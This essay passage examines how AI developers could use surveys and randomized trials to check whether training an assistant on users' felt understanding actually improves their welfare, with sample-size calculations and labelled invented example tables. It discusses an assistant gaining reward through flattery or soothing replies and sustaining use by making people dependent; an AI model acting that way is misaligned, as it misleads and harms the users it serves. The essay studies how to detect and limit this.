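*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses viewers' survey answers to rank videos. Under some videos, the company asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The researchers gave these answers their own part of the ranking model so that the far more numerous clicks wouldn't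 outweigh them. They report that this improved measures of satisfaction in live experiments, and the company now uses the system.

To validate the survey, Li and colleagues showed that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the videos. That is weak support, because the survey was introduced on the grounds that engagement is a poor guide to satisfaction. The question also covers only the viewer's immediate experience of one video, so it is closer to asking the woman how understood she feels at nine in the evening than to asking about her sister a month later.

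Other platforms predict the answers of people they didn't survey. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual items. YouTube, for example, trains a model on the answers it gets to predict what everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions to rank videos. An AI developer could similarly train a reward model on follow-up answers to predict from a conversation how a user will judge it a week later.

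The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. By the conversion used earlier for therapy outcomes, about 56% of the items in the top half of predictions would get above-median answers, compared with 50% by chance. The later outcomes of a conversation with an assistant may be even harder to predict, since they depend on events outside the conversation.

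Cunningham and colleagues conclude that surveys about individual items can help platforms keep their users. Changes in ranking can also affect how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Many of those experiments last only a week or two, and any single change to a feed is probably a small part of someone's life.

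Another problem with longer surveys is that few people answer them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with the weekly surveys on a news service that researchers built for long-term studies, even though they tried to keep the surveys short. If the people who answer are mostly those who liked the service, the results will make it look better than it is.

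### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and compares their average loneliness a month later. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. To achieve both, the difference must be about 2.80 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. (The 2.80 is 1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the power.)

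If *d* is the difference in standard deviations and *n* is the number of people with each version, the standard error is √(2/*n*). Setting *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

n = 2 × (2.80 / d)² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.005 | 628,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Researchers can reduce the number needed by also measuring loneliness at the start. If people's starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the starting score removes about half the variation in the final scores (0.7² = 0.49), and 800 people per version are enough to detect a difference of 0.10. Researchers have to recruit more than that to allow for dropouts.

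Detecting changes in rare harms requires much larger groups of users. To detect a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% in the share of users who show signs of emotional attachment, a company would need about 78,000 people using each version of the assistant. It could cover that many by scanning conversations automatically, but would struggle to do so with a questionnaire.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can find enough people for most of these comparisons, but it can't use the results to score individual replies. If the woman gets 200 replies in a month and then fills in one loneliness questionnaire, the company can't tell from her score which replies helped. And if sending the probing reply instead of the soothing one changed users' loneliness a month later by 0.005 standard deviations, detecting the difference would take over a million people in total. Reinforcement learning has to compare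 a huge number of replies, so in practice it needs a faster signal.

### Checking a fast signal against slow outcomes

Developers could still train on a fast signal and use slow outcomes to decide how far to trust it. *Positive Alignment* calls for short-term measures that predict long-term flourishing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes a simple check for online platforms, which have plenty of engagement data but few survey answers. If changes that increase engagement tend to make people report being worse off, the platform should rely on engagement less.

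For an assistant, the check could work like this:

1. The developer trains several versions with different amounts of weight on felt understanding.
2. It randomly assigns consenting users to the versions and measures how understood they feel in the first week.
3. Two months later, it measures loneliness, support from other people and whatever else it has decided should count as welfare.
4. It compares the gains in felt understanding with the gains in welfare from one version to the next.
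5. It reduces the weight or drops the signal once more felt understanding no longer brings more welfare.

The comparison has to be between versions of the assistant, because a correlation between users could arise just because people with easier lives feel better understood. The made-up results below are gains, in standard deviations, over a version trained with no weight on the feeling of being understood.

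| Weight on felt understanding | Gain in felt understanding | Gain in welfare after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Heavy | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Very heavy | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The last step made users feel better understood but left them worse off, so the developer should go back to the heavy weight or a lighter one. A developer who looked only at the correlation between the two gains would keep training, because it is still about 0.49 over all five versions, including the one with no weight. Detecting the 0.05 fall in welfare would take about 6,280 people with each version. A trial with 400 people each would probably find no significant difference, which might lead the developer to wrongly conclude that the last step was safe. It would be better to decide in advance how large a loss of welfare is unacceptable and make the trial big enough to rule it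 out.

In two cases described by Cunningham and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change reversed over time, so early measurements were misleading. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but higher after three months. However, the later measurements were still of product use, which an assistant could also sustain by making people dependent on it.

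The check has to continue as long as training does, since each new version may make users feel understood in new ways. Companies could run it with a paid panel of volunteers, so they wouldn't have to collect every user's mental health data. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the loneliest people might not sign up.

### Giving felt understanding a smaller role

A developer who wants some of the benefit of felt understanding without maximising it could set a minimum score for it, cap how much it adds to the reward, or measure it without ever training on it. Suppose the assistant can also send the woman a blunt reply that says only that her sister wants to make up and that she should ring. The table gives three replies invented scores from 0 to 1 for felt understanding and for "other aims", which covers honesty and real help.

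| Score or reward | Soothing reply | Probing reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted felt understanding | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Other aims | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Reward: sum of the two | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| Reward: sum, with felt understanding capped at 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| Reward: other aims, minus 0.50 if felt understanding is below 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Reward: other aims only | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

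With a plain sum, the soothing and probing replies tie, and any extra weight on the feeling of being understood would put the soothing reply ahead. The cap and the minimum both favour the probing reply, but they differ on replies that make users feel less understood than the probing reply does. Under the cap, a reply at 0.50 can gain as much from flattery as from real help until it reaches 0.60. Under the minimum, a reply at 0.55 gains nothing from flattery, but a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers a reply's total by half a point. Training would probably push the model to stay safely above the minimum.

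A minimum fits Suh and colleagues' finding that conversations with even one poor reply got much lower ratings overall. Avoiding replies that leave someone feeling dismissed is probably more important than making a good reply slightly warmer. But it is hard to predict which replies will fall short. In the same study, a language model's predictions of users' ratings were barely more accurate than always guessing "very good", which would have been right 47% of the time. The predictions still had a modest rank correlation of 0.37 with the real ratings, and newer models may do better. However, only 20 of the 672 conversations averaged "poor" or "very poor", so the study had few examples of the conversations a minimum is supposed to prevent.

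The right minimum also depends on the request. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci compare warm and neutral replies to three invented requests for help. For a person in crisis, they suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by clear steps towards human help, without promising lasting companionship. For someone asking why an office rejected their application, a neutral explanation may be enough. A single minimum for all conversations would add sympathy to replies that don't need it.

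If the developer measures the feeling of being understood but doesn't train on it, flattery earns no reward, but the blunt reply scores slightly higher than the probing one. That might be a mistake if the woman would close the chat on reading the blunt reply. The other training aims would have to include whether people can take in what the assistant tells them.

A company can keep the measurement out of training and still select for the feeling of being understood when it chooses which version to release. If ten versions vary at random, the one whose users feel most understood will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. Cunningham and colleagues describe how platforms pursue a measure at four levels, which are the ranking formula, launch decisions, a team's target over several months, and a goal for the whole company.

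The company could instead use the measurement as a warning. *USM* (2024) describes short-video platforms using surveys to monitor satisfaction, compare versions and limit bad experiences. If users of an assistant reported feeling much less understood, the company would delay the release until someone had read the conversations and found out why. A rise would not affect the decision to release.
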